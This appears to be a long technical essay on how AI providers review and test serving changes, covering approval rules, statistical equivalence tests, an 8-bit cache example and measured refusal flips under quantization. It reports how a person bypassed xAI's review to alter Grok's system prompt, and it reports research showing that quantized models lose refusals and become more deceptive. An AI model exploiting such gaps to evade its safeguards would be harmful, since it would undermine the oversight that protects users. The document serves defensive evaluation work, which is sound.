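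The survey shows an association, and the cause could run the other way. A company with fragile systems has more outages, and managers often respond to an outage by adding an approval step. Two of the four measures also track speed, so any organisation that makes its engineers wait for a board scores worse on them almost by definition. The failure rate is a fairer test, though finding no benefit there doesn't prove that none exists. The report also describes earlier research on failure rates inconsistently. One sentence says heavy approval was "negatively correlated" with failure rates, which would mean fewer failures, but the next paragraph says earlier work found no such benefit. The researchers probably meant a positive correlation or none. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, in a passage quoted by the software vendor Kosli, reports no correlation.

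The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, analysed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. The firms' change boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected nothing all year. Teams may fix their proposals before the meeting, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is useless, but a board that never rejects anything is probably adding little scrutiny. Major changes still caused incidents 3.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for all changes, but this doesn't prove that review was useless either, because major changes are harder to begin with.

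The FCA also found that firms releasing smaller changes more often had fewer incidents, which fits DORA's view. But firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year did better than firms with newer ones. The survey in *The New Change Management*, by the analyst firm Forrester, found no link between sending every change to a board and better availability or failure rates, but it found a strong link between effective change management and availability. The evidence counts much more against sending every change to one board than against formal oversight.

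Another objection to applying DORA's finding to AI models is that the researchers did not study changes in model behaviour. They counted a change as failed if it degraded the service and someone then had to repair it. If an 8-bit cache made a model slightly more likely to answer harmful requests, but the service stayed up and nobody issued a repair, the change would count as a success under DORA's definition. Peer review is also weaker here, because a second inference engineer has much the same training and targets as the first and will tend to miss the same things.

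The objection is sound, but it doesn't justify using a change board, because board members who know little about refusals would miss the problem too. DORA warns that people so far from a change may not understand its implications. Somebody needs the right expertise, a test that can detect the problem and the authority to stop the release. Giving a specialist function a veto meets all three needs, as long as the specialist has time to use it.

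In its current guidance on change approval, DORA says boards should still help teams coordinate and weigh in on business decisions such as trading risk against time to market. Accepting worse answers in return for more memory is such a decision. So peer review with automated gates is enough for changes that need only a record or an equivalence test. Changes that need a behaviour or safety review should go to a risk owner, and a separate function should be able to refuse them.

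Veto power can also make reviewers too cautious. A reviewer rarely bears the consequences of a delay but may be blamed for approving a change, so it is easier to refuse or keep asking for more tests. A company can limit this by requiring a written reason and a deadline for every veto, and by letting the risk owner appeal.

### Grok and the review that somebody went around

All these arrangements depend on a change reaching its reviewers. Early on 14 May 2025, somebody altered the system prompt of xAI's Grok on X. Grok then began writing about "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users who had not asked about it. In a statement that The Decoder dates to 16 May, xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" and said it had restored the earlier prompt.

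xAI already had a review process for prompt changes. It said the person responsible had circumvented it, as Neowin reported, and that the new instruction, which told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violated the company's policies. It did not name the person.

Something similar had happened in February, when Grok briefly censored unflattering mentions of Donald Trump and Elon Musk, xAI's founder. According to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, said a rogue employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused either man of spreading misinformation. The company reversed the change once users began to point it out. It said the employee had previously worked at OpenAI, but that does not explain how one person could make the edit.

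Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists three corrections that xAI promised after the May incident. The company said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and set up a team to respond at any hour to bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

The company did publish the prompts, as *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* confirms. The extra checks and the response team are internal, and the only evidence for them is xAI's own announcement. Soon after xAI promised to publish the prompts, the researcher Renée DiResta warned that publication might be "transparency theater" and end as soon as it embarrassed Musk. She also called for companies to disclose when they adjust a model by hand in response to the news or an executive's decision.

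Outsiders can't confirm that an employee acted alone in either case. The lesson for oversight is the same if the instruction came from someone more senior, because one person could still change what a public chatbot said without a second person's agreement. xAI says it had a review process in May, so a written policy requiring review would not have prevented this.

Security staff can make the rule harder to break by having the production system reject any prompt that lacks two recorded approvals and by removing administrators' ability to edit the live text directly. Engineers may still need a way to bypass these controls when the approval system fails. Any bypass should immediately alert people in another team, so that one person can't bypass the controls quietly. The hourly comparison between the live stack and the approved record, which the inventory makes possible, would catch an edit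 that got past all these measures. A delay of up to an hour is long for a chatbot that posts in public, but shorter than waiting for complaints.

These controls do little unless they also apply to executives. An engineer who can refuse a colleague may find it much harder to refuse the founder. If the system requires a second approval for everyone's changes, the engineer does not have to argue with the founder.

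### Who saves the money and who gets the worse answer

A team can also follow every rule and still approve a bad change, because the savings go to its own budget while users bear the losses. Suppose a provider uses 1,000 accelerators at two dollars an hour each, and an 8-bit cache lets it serve the same traffic with 750. This saves about 4.4 million dollars a year, which the inference team can show. Now suppose the change makes one answer in 2,000 noticeably worse. With ten million answers a day, that is 5,000 worse answers daily, spread over people who don't know that anything changed, and the loss doesn't appear in the inference team's budget.

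If the engineers who built a change also choose the tests and set the limits, they will tend to choose tests the change can pass, even if they are honest. They have spent months on the change and understand its benefits in detail, but they see the harm only as a small drop in an average score.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's internal tests, the model was slightly less intelligent and much faster at medium effort on most tasks. The lower setting also made users' allowances last longer. Anthropic explained the reason inside the product and let users switch back, but most kept the default. After complaints, the company restored the higher setting on 7 April and called the change the wrong tradeoff.

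Users benefited from the shorter waits, so the company wasn't simply saving money at their expense. The tests had detected the loss of intelligence, but Anthropic misjudged how much it mattered, and better measurement alone would not have corrected that. Anthropic has since promised broader evaluations and slower releases for any change that might reduce intelligence, but it didn't say in the post who will decide whether a measured loss is acceptable.

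Someone whose targets don't include the saving from a change should decide whether it goes ahead. The inference team should still take part, because a reviewer who ignores cost will refuse changes that would let the provider serve more people or answer them sooner. The team should state the benefit of the change and explain any error it introduces. Evaluators who report to a different manager should choose the tests and set the limits.

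### Assigning the 8-bit cache

The provider that wants to store its KV cache at 8 bits has already placed the change in the safety tier. The following assignment of reviewers might work.

The engineer who wrote the change proposes it but can't approve it. A second inference engineer checks the conversion code, including the separate scaling factors for each request. A site reliability engineer checks how the change would be reversed, which gets harder once the provider has filled the freed memory with new conversations. Returning to 16 bits would then double the space needed for the cache, and the service might not have enough.

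Model evaluators compare the answers for each main type of use, especially in long conversations. Safety staff repeat the earlier safety evaluations, and safeguards engineers confirm that the classifiers still use 16-bit caches. A product manager identifies the customers most likely to notice a difference. Legal staff check whether any contract or public document promises a particular precision or advance notice of changes. Security staff only need to read the record, unless the new format changes how requests from different customers share memory.

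The risk owner should be the executive responsible for the chat model's quality, not the head of inference, whose budget gains from any savings a change produces. The head of safety can veto any change that weakens refusals or safeguards, and any reviewer can ask for a two-day hold to investigate a doubt.

If the head of safety refuses and the risk owner disagrees, the risk owner can appeal to the senior safety committee, which answers within five working days. The cache stays at 16 bits in the meantime. The committee records its reasons, including those of any member who dissents. If the chief executive can overrule the committee, they should have to do so in writing, and the company's directors should hear about it. Internal auditors later include the case in their sample and check that the people named in the policy approved the change.

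This review involves about ten people, which would be far too many for a change as small as a compiler flag. But most of them answer one narrow question, and the provider can reuse their answers when it moves its next model to the same cache format.

### Changes that can't wait

In an emergency, the people who must approve a change may be unavailable. The firms in the FCA's sample made over 33,000 emergency changes in 2019, between 3 and 5 percent of the total, but at some firms the share was almost 20 percent. The regulator linked emergency changes to old technology, which breaks more often. A high share may also mean that teams call changes urgent to avoid the usual review.

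About 1.5 percent of these emergency changes caused a new incident, slightly below the average for all changes. The true rate may be higher because, as the FCA points out, an incident was often already open when staff made the change, so further trouble may not have counted as new. The FCA also says staff may take more care when they know the risk is high.

DORA advises making the normal change process fast enough to use in emergencies too. This works for a small repair with good automated tests, but a three-day safety evaluation takes too long to run during an outage. The provider needs to decide beforehand what a few people on duty may do without that evaluation.

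The approval engineers need during an incident should depend on what the change does. An on-call engineer should be able to restore an approved version alone, since waiting prolongs the harm. A new patch needs approval from a second person, preferably from another team. A patch that weakens a safeguard needs approval from safety staff, so they must keep someone on call too. If that person can't be reached, engineers can switch off the affected feature or limit its use instead.

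OpenAI's edit to the system prompt on that Sunday night in April 2025 was an emergency serving change. The company had good reason to hurry, because the full rollback took about another day. But a prompt written late at night to correct one behaviour can easily disturb another, and OpenAI doesn't say who checked the wording. Under the rules above, the edit would have needed a second person's approval at the time and, if the company meant to keep it, a full review on Monday.

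A shortage of memory would not justify an emergency switch to the 8-bit cache. Surges in traffic are foreseeable, and the provider can respond by reducing the maximum conversation length or making some users wait. If the provider wants to keep the 8-bit cache in reserve, it should have the reviewers approve that use in advance.

### When AI writes the code

Review depends on engineers having time to read changes, and AI tools now write code much faster than people can. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. This figure counts lines that reached production and excludes scripts and experiments. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but the additional lines still give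 reviewers more to read.

The company says human code review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can merge. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described the same shift to Fortune (2026) and said the company had responded by using a team of Claude instances to review code.

Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on old changes and found it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. This is useful because those bugs had all passed the reviews in place at the time, and the automated check takes no engineer's time. The company doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raised, which determines whether engineers will keep reading its warnings. The result also may not carry over to code written by Claude, because engineers wrote the earlier code themselves, and Claude may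 miss the same mistakes when reviewing code as when writing it. The fault that made Claude Code lose its own reasoning in March 2026 had passed both human and automated reviews.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed record of what happened to review at another company, a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that others can review) they merged within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

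The firm reached its target in the tenth month. By the end, AI tools had written about 90 percent of the pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
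| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The shares understate the change because the total grew so much. Together, the two sets of figures imply that the number of pull requests with no human review rose roughly ninefold. The number that received a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, far too little to keep up with the extra volume. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, and approved about twice as many as before without comment.

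The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were not noticeably more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss many defects and problems that emerge slowly. The firm was unusually favourable to AI tools, with no limit on spending, and the researchers could not assign the tools at random. A provider should be even more cautious about applying the result to its serving stack, because engineers reverse a change only after someone notices the harm, and a slight shift in a model's answers might go unnoticed.

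These findings also weaken the case for relying on peer review, which DORA recommends. He and colleagues point out that DORA's measures assume humans write the code. An approval without a comment satisfies a rule that someone other than the author must agree, even if the reviewer barely looked at the change. When an AI tool wrote the change and another instance of the same model reviewed it, such an approval may be the only human judgement in the process.

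He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can merge without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. In a serving stack, people should still read at least the code for the routing rules, sampling, the cache format and everything the safeguard classifiers run on. For these parts, the provider can require reviewers to write down how a change could affect the model's answers, and internal auditors can check how often that note is blank or copied from the author's description.

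## Testing whether outputs stay the same

Reviewers who can't read every line of a change can still measure how it affects the model's answers. It makes sense to start with tests that take seconds and can trace a problem to a particular piece of code, and to run slower tests only on changes that pass. *MemVanta* (2026), a paper on running compressed models on ordinary processors, follows this order, comparing layers and logits with those of a trusted engine, then generated text, then scores on a small set of tasks.

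To set the tolerance for an equivalence test, engineers need to measure how much the reference stack's answers vary. They can compare the reference with itself 99 times, at different loads and on every approved hardware pool, and use the largest difference as the tolerance. A change with no effect then has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding it, provided engineers run the final comparison in the same way. They should leave out any pool that hasn't passed testing on its own, because a faulty pool would widen the tolerance and hide similar faults.

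This works for changes that the team intends to be exact. An 8-bit KV cache will probably change answers by more than the reference varies on its own, so it needs a different kind of limit.

### Component tests

A component test runs one kernel on sample inputs and compares the results with those of a trusted version. It catches wrong formulas, misplaced indices and missing scaling factors within seconds.

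The tolerance matters more than it may seem. *Optimizing PyTorch Inference with LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), in which AI agents rewrite programs to run faster, takes over a tolerance from earlier work. It accepts each number in the output if

|reference − new| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |new|

For numbers near 10, this tolerance allows an error of about 0.11. For a correct value of 0.001, it allows an error ten times that value, so a kernel that returned zero would pass. According to the paper, the tolerance also lets some programs pass after they reduce precision to 16 bits. A safer method is to compute the formula in 32 or 64 bits, measure how far the current kernel's output is from that result, and allow the new kernel about the same error. Engineers should test with inputs recorded from real requests as well as random ones, since real inputs can contain rare, very large values.

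Even a good component test misses errors that build up across the model. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five inference engines with a reference implementation and measured the similarity after every layer. Small differences from the engines' own kernels accumulated until a different token ranked highest. The study found no single faulty layer, so every kernel could have passed its own test.

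### Log probabilities

The next test runs the whole model. Engineers give both stacks the same text and compare the log probabilities each assigns to the next token at every position. They shouldn't let each stack write its own answer, because after the first different word they would be comparing two different texts. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a paper on auditing AI providers, describes this problem and proposes an ideal full-precision run as the reference. Harmless numerical error should then produce a stable, predictable spread of distances from the reference, while aggressive quantization or a substituted model should produce clearly larger distances.

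This test gives a lot of information for the compute it uses, because a text of 10,000 tokens yields 10,000 measurements, while a benchmark question yields one right or wrong answer. According to *MemVanta*, large differences can reveal mismatched tokenizers, errors in how the engine encodes word positions, and quantization bugs. For most of the engines that Pape and colleagues tested, the typical difference in the top token's log probability was below 0.01. A difference of 0.1 changes the probability by about 10 percent, which is enough to change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied.

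*DiFR* (2025) shows that reference scores can stay nearly the same across different correct setups. It reports scores for over 600,000 tokens from each of five correct setups of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The setups differed in GPU type, engine, or how they split the model across chips. Each token's score was its negative log probability. In all five setups, the average score was 0.27 and the 99th percentile was 2.81. The 99.9th percentile ranged only from 3.93 to 4.06.

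Engineers should set limits on both the average score and the extremes. If a fault raised the score of one token in 500 to 10, the average would rise by only about 0.02, but the 99.9th percentile would rise from 4 to 10. Engineers should also introduce a few deliberate faults, such as a wrong scaling factor, to check that the test detects them. If the reference's own log probabilities fluctuate, they can treat each log probability as a sample from a distribution and compare the distributions, as Chauvin and colleagues do from outside the provider.

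A log-probability test can miss faults in the sampling code, which runs after the log-probabilities are computed. Pape and colleagues found that Ollama, a popular engine for running models locally, penalized repeated words by default. Switching the penalty off raised one reasoning model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, by 11.7 points. Comparing log-probabilities computed before the penalty was applied would not have revealed the problem.

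### Generated text

Comparing complete answers tests the sampling code and everything after it. A test that required identical text would usually reject a harmless change, as the 80 different answers about Richard Feynman showed. Engineers can instead compare where two answers first differ, how long each one is and whether the final answers agree. In one test by Pape and colleagues, a reasoning model's answers to difficult science questions were over 9,000 tokens shorter on average under Ollama than on the reference. Rounding noise is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

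Many faults don't crash the inference engine. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) found that over 35 percent of the bugs it studied showed up as something other than a crash. It lists five possible signs of a fault: garbled characters, incoherent meaning, inconsistent outputs, abnormal lengths and repeated strings. A script can check thousands of answers for most of these and compare their frequency with the reference's. But even if 3,000 answers contain no garbled characters, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence.

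These checks also pass a fluent answer that happens to be wrong. To catch that, engineers need questions with known answers.

### How many benchmark questions are enough?

Suppose a model answers 70 percent of questions correctly and a change lowers this to 67 percent, a drop about as large as the 3 percent one that Anthropic found late in the Claude Code case. Engineers could test each stack on its own random set of questions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop (the test's power), with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, they would need this many for each stack:

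n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. The middle term measures how much right-or-wrong results vary by chance. Since the formula divides by the square of the drop, detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many questions.

Much of the chance variation arises because some questions are harder than others, and this cancels out if both stacks answer the same questions. Only questions that one stack gets right and the other gets wrong then matter. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapt a classical formula for this case. If the stacks disagree on a share d of m questions, the smallest drop δ that the test can reliably detect is at most

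δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(d / m), so m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

| Questions on which the stacks disagree | Needed to detect a 3-point drop | Needed to detect a 1-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 440 | about 3,900 |
| 10% | about 870 | about 7,800 |
| 20% | about 1,740 | about 15,700 |

If the two stacks disagree on 10 percent of questions, the paired test needs fewer than a quarter as many questions per stack as the unpaired test. If their results on each question were unrelated, they would disagree on about 43 percent of questions, and the paired test would need roughly 3,760 questions per stack, the same as the unpaired test.

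Zhuang and colleagues assumed rates of 5 and 10 percent. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues measured them at Amazon in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,282 questions. Repeating the same command changed the score on 1.3 percent of questions, and switching the engine, the number of GPUs or the GPU type changed it on 2.4 to 2.8 percent. None of these harmless variants was significantly less accurate. An 8-bit KV cache changed the score on 9.0 percent of questions for this model and on 4.2 percent for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The rates in the table's first two rows therefore look realistic.

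Kübler and colleagues use a version of McNemar's 1947 test to decide whether accuracy fell. If a change is harmless, the model's answers should go from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. Suppose that out of 870 answers, 57 go from right to wrong and 31 go from wrong to right. If both directions were equally likely, 57 or more of those 88 answers would go from right to wrong only about 0.4 percent of the time, so the model has probably become less accurate.

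By this method, the 8-bit cache lowered the smaller model's score by 0.79 percentage points and the larger one's by 0.29, and the team classed both losses as statistically significant. Both would have passed under a rule of thumb from earlier research that treats differences of up to 2 points as negligible. The larger model's result is less certain. The team flags a loss if any of three related tests reaches the 5 percent level, so the combined false-alarm rate could be as high as 15 percent, and only two of the three tests reached that level for the larger model. A single test pooling the team's 20,282 questions would also miss a real drop of 0.29 points about a third of the time. The team's setting also runs the attention calculation in 8 bits, so storing the cache in 8 bits may cause a smaller loss on its own.

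Such large tests take a lot of compute, but many of the questions don't help detect changes. Kübler and colleagues ran the small model ten times with slightly random sampling on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 questions, to find the questions on which its score never changed. Removing these cut the benchmark almost in half but kept 89 percent of the score changes that the 8-bit cache caused. The shortened test is useful only for comparing stacks, because its scores no longer reflect the model's accuracy on the full benchmark.

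Both stacks must also receive identical prompts. When Zhuang and colleagues reworded the instructions around the questions, scores on one benchmark changed by 2 to 10 points, while the largest difference they saw from 4-bit quantization was 3.2 points.

### Why benchmarks miss faults

A model can recover from an isolated error, such as a wrong digit that a fault introduces in the middle of a calculation, and most benchmarks count only the final answer. In the GSM8K runs by Xin and colleagues, server load changed the wording far more often than the final answer, so the score reflected only a small part of what had changed.

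Test suites also cover only a small part of what users do. Pape and colleagues found that Ollama silently put an extra start marker before prompts. Removing it raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on GSM8K by 8.3 points but made no difference to a small Qwen3 model, whose prompt format doesn't use such a marker. An engineer who tested only the Qwen3 model would have missed the fault. Similarly, short mathematics problems can't show whether an 8-bit cache loses details from a conversation of 100,000 tokens.

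Rare configurations are even harder to cover. A provider with ten models, three types of chip, three ways of splitting a model across chips and two cache formats has 180 combinations. Suppose one combination handles 1 percent of requests and a fault halves its accuracy from 70 to 35 percent. Accuracy across all requests then falls by only 0.35 points. At 5 percent disagreement, engineers would need about 32,000 questions to detect this, and they would never detect it if their benchmark ran on other machines. Testing each configuration separately would reveal the drop with a few dozen questions. It would still miss some faults, since Guo and colleagues report from Alibaba that certain errors appear only under sustained traffic, on mixed hardware or across a whole fleet.

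### Long agent tasks

In a long agent task, the model works through many steps, such as reading files, running programs and correcting its own mistakes. This test is the most expensive, and the only one here that exercises caching, conversation management and tool calls together for hours. It might have caught the fault that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning, but only if the test had left the session idle for more than an hour, as real users do.

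Small faults matter more in tasks with many steps. If a change spoils one step in 500, a 200-step task has a 33 percent chance of containing at least one spoiled step. Fewer tasks than that will fail, since the model can often recover, but engineers can't use short benchmarks to work out how many fewer.

However, few providers can afford to run thousands of such tasks for each change. With 300 tasks and 20 percent disagreement, the smallest reliably detectable drop under the paired formula is about 7 points. Agents can also take different routes on the same task, so engineers should run each task several times on the reference to measure how often its results differ between runs. They should then read the records of tasks that succeeded on the old stack and failed on the new one. Ten failures in which the model stopped following an early instruction are a useful warning, even when the overall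 score is too noisy to be conclusive.

### Alibaba's validation process

Guo and colleagues (November 2026) give the most detailed published account of how an operator combines such tests, describing the validation of Alibaba's engine. A new model passes through six readiness states before it serves ordinary traffic.

| State | What it means |
|---|---|
| Available | The developer has released the model's files |
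| Correctness-ready | The outputs pass defined comparisons with a reference implementation |
| Performance-ready | The model meets targets for speed, capacity and use of resources |
| Integration-ready | Engineers have connected it to the surrounding services |
| Canary-ready | It can safely receive a restricted share of production traffic |
| Production-ready | It can handle production traffic at the required service level |

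Later changes to the shared engine go through regression validation, which checks that existing services still work. The team first identifies which models, number formats, parallel layouts (ways of splitting a model across chips) and serving paths the change affects, then tests those configurations. If an engineer edited the code that loads 8-bit weights, the team would test every kind of model that uses such weights, even if the edit was meant for only one model. Before a production release, the team tests more broadly for unexpected interactions.

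The team then runs the comparisons. Each behavioural test specifies the requests, sampling settings, reference outputs and tolerances. An error during a request or comparison counts as a failure. Other tests measure speed and check that the engine releases memory when users cancel requests.

Next, the team checks that all the planned comparisons ran. If 40 of 200 tests never start and the other 160 pass, a report that counts only failures will show none. Alibaba's system checks that reports are complete and records missing baselines and invalid measurements. When engineers change the test system itself, they compare the old and new lists of tests, hardware and settings to make sure they haven't lost any coverage.

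A version that passes goes into a limited production rollout. Engineers compare its error rate, abnormal outputs, speed and resource use with those of the version already in service. A regression pauses the rollout, and the engineers may restore the old version.

Other providers could adopt most of this process, particularly the completeness checks. It is unknown how well the process protects the quality of answers, because this is the operator's own account and doesn't include how often behavioural regressions were missed. Guo and colleagues report that in one cluster, over about 80 days, fewer than 0.01 percent of requests failed on nearly all of the later days. The failures they list are mostly lost connections, timeouts and memory shortages, and a request that returned a fluent but wrong answer would count as a success.

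### Exact reproducibility as a release standard

A provider could avoid arguments about tolerances by requiring identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines this to mean that every run must produce logits that match bit for bit at each position when the model, configuration, prompt and initial sampler state are fixed.

Existing engines don't always produce the same outputs, even in the modes designed for reproducibility. Qin and colleagues varied how the engines batched requests, split prompts and reused caches. They also compared the logits for tokens generated one by one with the logits for the same tokens processed as part of a prompt. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every test. SGLang's deterministic mode, with one of its two attention libraries, passed every batching and splitting test but matched only 3 of 384 pairs in the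 comparison of generated and prompt tokens. On Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, both engines' modes showed mismatches in all four kinds of test. The researchers caution that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug for the engine's intended use.

Their own engine, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons, and they backed this with a formal proof of almost 65,000 lines. Vosti is slower than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang and so far runs on only one GPU. Estimates of the slowdown in other systems vary widely. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead of SGLang's deterministic mode at about 34 percent, while *CoRun* found that batch-invariant operators reduced throughput by up to 74 percent. At the upper figure, a provider would need nearly four times as many accelerators to serve the same traffic.

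Identical outputs can also be wrong. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zeros would be perfectly deterministic. Their guarantee, like those of the other deterministic modes, holds only within one configuration, and many serving changes alter that configuration. Requiring exact reproducibility before releasing any serving change would be expensive and would rule out many useful improvements.

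Bit-for-bit equality is a good standard for changes that shouldn't alter the arithmetic, such as a rewritten scheduler or a new way of arranging cache pages in memory. If both versions run in a mode that has proved reproducible for that model, a single differing bit reveals a fault, and engineers don't need thousands of questions to find it. They can compare the versions on test machines without slowing the service for users. However, the reproducible mode may use different kernels from those used in production, so engineers must also repeat the ordinary tests with production settings.

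### An acceptance rule for the 8-bit cache

The 8-bit cache can't produce identical logits, so the provider needs to set a limit on how much quality can be lost. Its evaluators write the following rule before the first run. The numbers are illustrative, and another provider might reasonably choose stricter ones.

1. Both stacks use the same weights, prompts and sampling settings. The reference is the original 16-bit stack, even if the provider has approved other changes since.
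2. On fixed texts, the average log probability per token falls by no more than 0.01. This must hold separately for short texts, for texts of around 10,000 tokens and for texts of around 100,000 tokens.
3. Both stacks answer the same 8,000 questions, 1,000 from each of eight main types of use. The upper confidence limit for the loss of accuracy must be below 1 percentage point overall and below 3 points in each type of use.
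4. Garbled, repetitive or abnormally short answers are no more frequent than in the reference's own repeated runs.
5. Both stacks attempt 300 long tasks, including some with long pauses. Evaluators read every case that changed from success to failure, and any failure they trace to the cache blocks the release.
6. Every planned test finishes on every hardware pool. A missing result counts as a failure.

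For the third condition, let b be the number of questions that got worse, c the number that got better and m the total. The upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval is approximately

(b − c) / m + 1.645 × √(b + c) / m

Suppose 230 of the 8,000 answers get worse and 206 get better. The measured loss is 0.3 points and the upper limit is 0.73, so the cache passes the overall condition. If stacks disagree on 5 percent of questions, a cache with a true loss of 0.3 points has about an 88 percent chance of passing, and one with a true loss of 1 point has a 5 percent chance.

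Evaluators use this limit because a change can meet the more familiar requirement, "no significant difference", just because the test was small. With only 400 questions, 12 answers might get worse and 8 better. McNemar's test would find no significant difference, but the upper limit on the loss would be 2.8 points, so the provider couldn't rule out a serious loss. Under the rule, the team would have to collect more evidence.

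The risk owner has to approve the 1-point limit because it allows some loss of quality to save memory. If the cache fails only on very long texts, the provider could keep those conversations at 16 bits and use 8 bits for the rest. That would save less memory, because long conversations fill most of the cache, and it would add a routing rule that needs its own tests. A cache that passes all six conditions still has to go through the refusal tests before release.

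## Testing whether safety behaviour survives the change

The provider ran all its safety evaluations with a 16-bit KV cache, so it doesn't yet know whether the model will still refuse the same harmful requests with an 8-bit one.

Accuracy tests can't show whether safety behaviour survives a change. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, run with 4-bit weights. Its accuracy on one set of medical exam questions fell by only 1.7 percent, but its refusal score for harmful medical requests fell by about 18 percent, from 0.373 to 0.307.

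### What to repeat and what to carry over

If the changed stack produces bit-for-bit identical outputs, every earlier safety result still applies. After an approximate change, evaluators have to decide whether each result still applies. The division below is a recommendation for the 8-bit cache.

| Earlier evaluation | Does the result carry over to the 8-bit cache? |
|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | No. Repeat it and compare the stacks prompt by prompt |
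| Wrongful refusal of harmless requests | No. Repeat it |
| Deception, privacy, treatment of users in distress | No. Each needs its own test |
| Attacks devised by human testers | Partly. Replay the saved attacks, then let testers try new ones for a day or two |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge useful for weapons | Mostly. Coarser numbers are unlikely to add knowledge, so a short check is enough |
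| Accuracy of the safeguard classifiers | Partly. Their own stack hasn't changed, but the answers they read may have |

The entry on dangerous capabilities would be different for a change to the product layer. A higher reasoning-effort setting or a new tool can make a model more capable, so evaluators would have to repeat the dangerous-capability tests too.

One safety test can't replace the others. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that instruction-following, refusal and deception changed independently when models ran with quantized weights, and that deception was more sensitive than refusal. An evaluator who repeated only the refusal test could miss a larger change in deception.

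When testers replay a long saved attack, it may fail only because its messages no longer fit the conversation. The original tester wrote each message in response to the model's last reply, so if the new stack replies differently at the second turn, the saved third message may not make sense. Testers therefore need to continue some of these conversations by hand.

### Counting refusal flips

A refusal flip is a harmful request that the model refuses on the reference stack and answers on the changed one. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, measure these flips as a share of the original refusals:

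conditional flip rate = (requests refused on the reference and answered on the changed stack) / (requests refused on the reference)

The team tested eleven open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts from five test sets. One set, with 541 prompts, measures instruction-following, and the other four concern safety. Each model answered with its usual cache and then with caches stored at fewer bits per value, while its weights stayed the same. A separate classifier, WildGuard, labelled each answer as a refusal or not.

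The results for Mistral-7B show why evaluators should compare results prompt by prompt. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, the model refused 328 (63.1 percent) with its normal cache and 322 (61.9 percent) with a 4-bit cache. With the 4-bit cache, it answered 50 of the prompts it had originally refused (15.2 percent) and refused 44 that it had originally answered. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall refusal rate fell by only about one point.

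Beam's developer did repeat its safety suite on quantized versions of the model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The original version refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests, and an 8-bit version with an 8-bit KV cache did so for 89.7 percent. Compliance with harmless requests also barely changed. Repeating the suite is good practice and the result is reassuring, but these totals, like Mistral's, could hide flips in both directions on individual requests.

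### What happened at 4 and 8 bits

With a 4-bit cache, Mistral's perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better), rose only from 5.22 to 5.37. An operator who watched only perplexity might well have approved the change. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3 percent of its refusals at 4 bits, but its perplexity also rose from 6.5 to almost 45,000, so any ordinary quality test would have caught the failure.

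Xu and colleagues found no precision below 16 bits that was safe for every model. The table gives conditional flip rates for six of the eleven models, including results on HarmBench, a set of 320 harmful requests that the models refused less often to begin with.

| Model | AdvBench, 4 bits | AdvBench, 8 bits | HarmBench, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
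| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2% | 2.7% | 6.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.6% | 3.2% | 10.0% |

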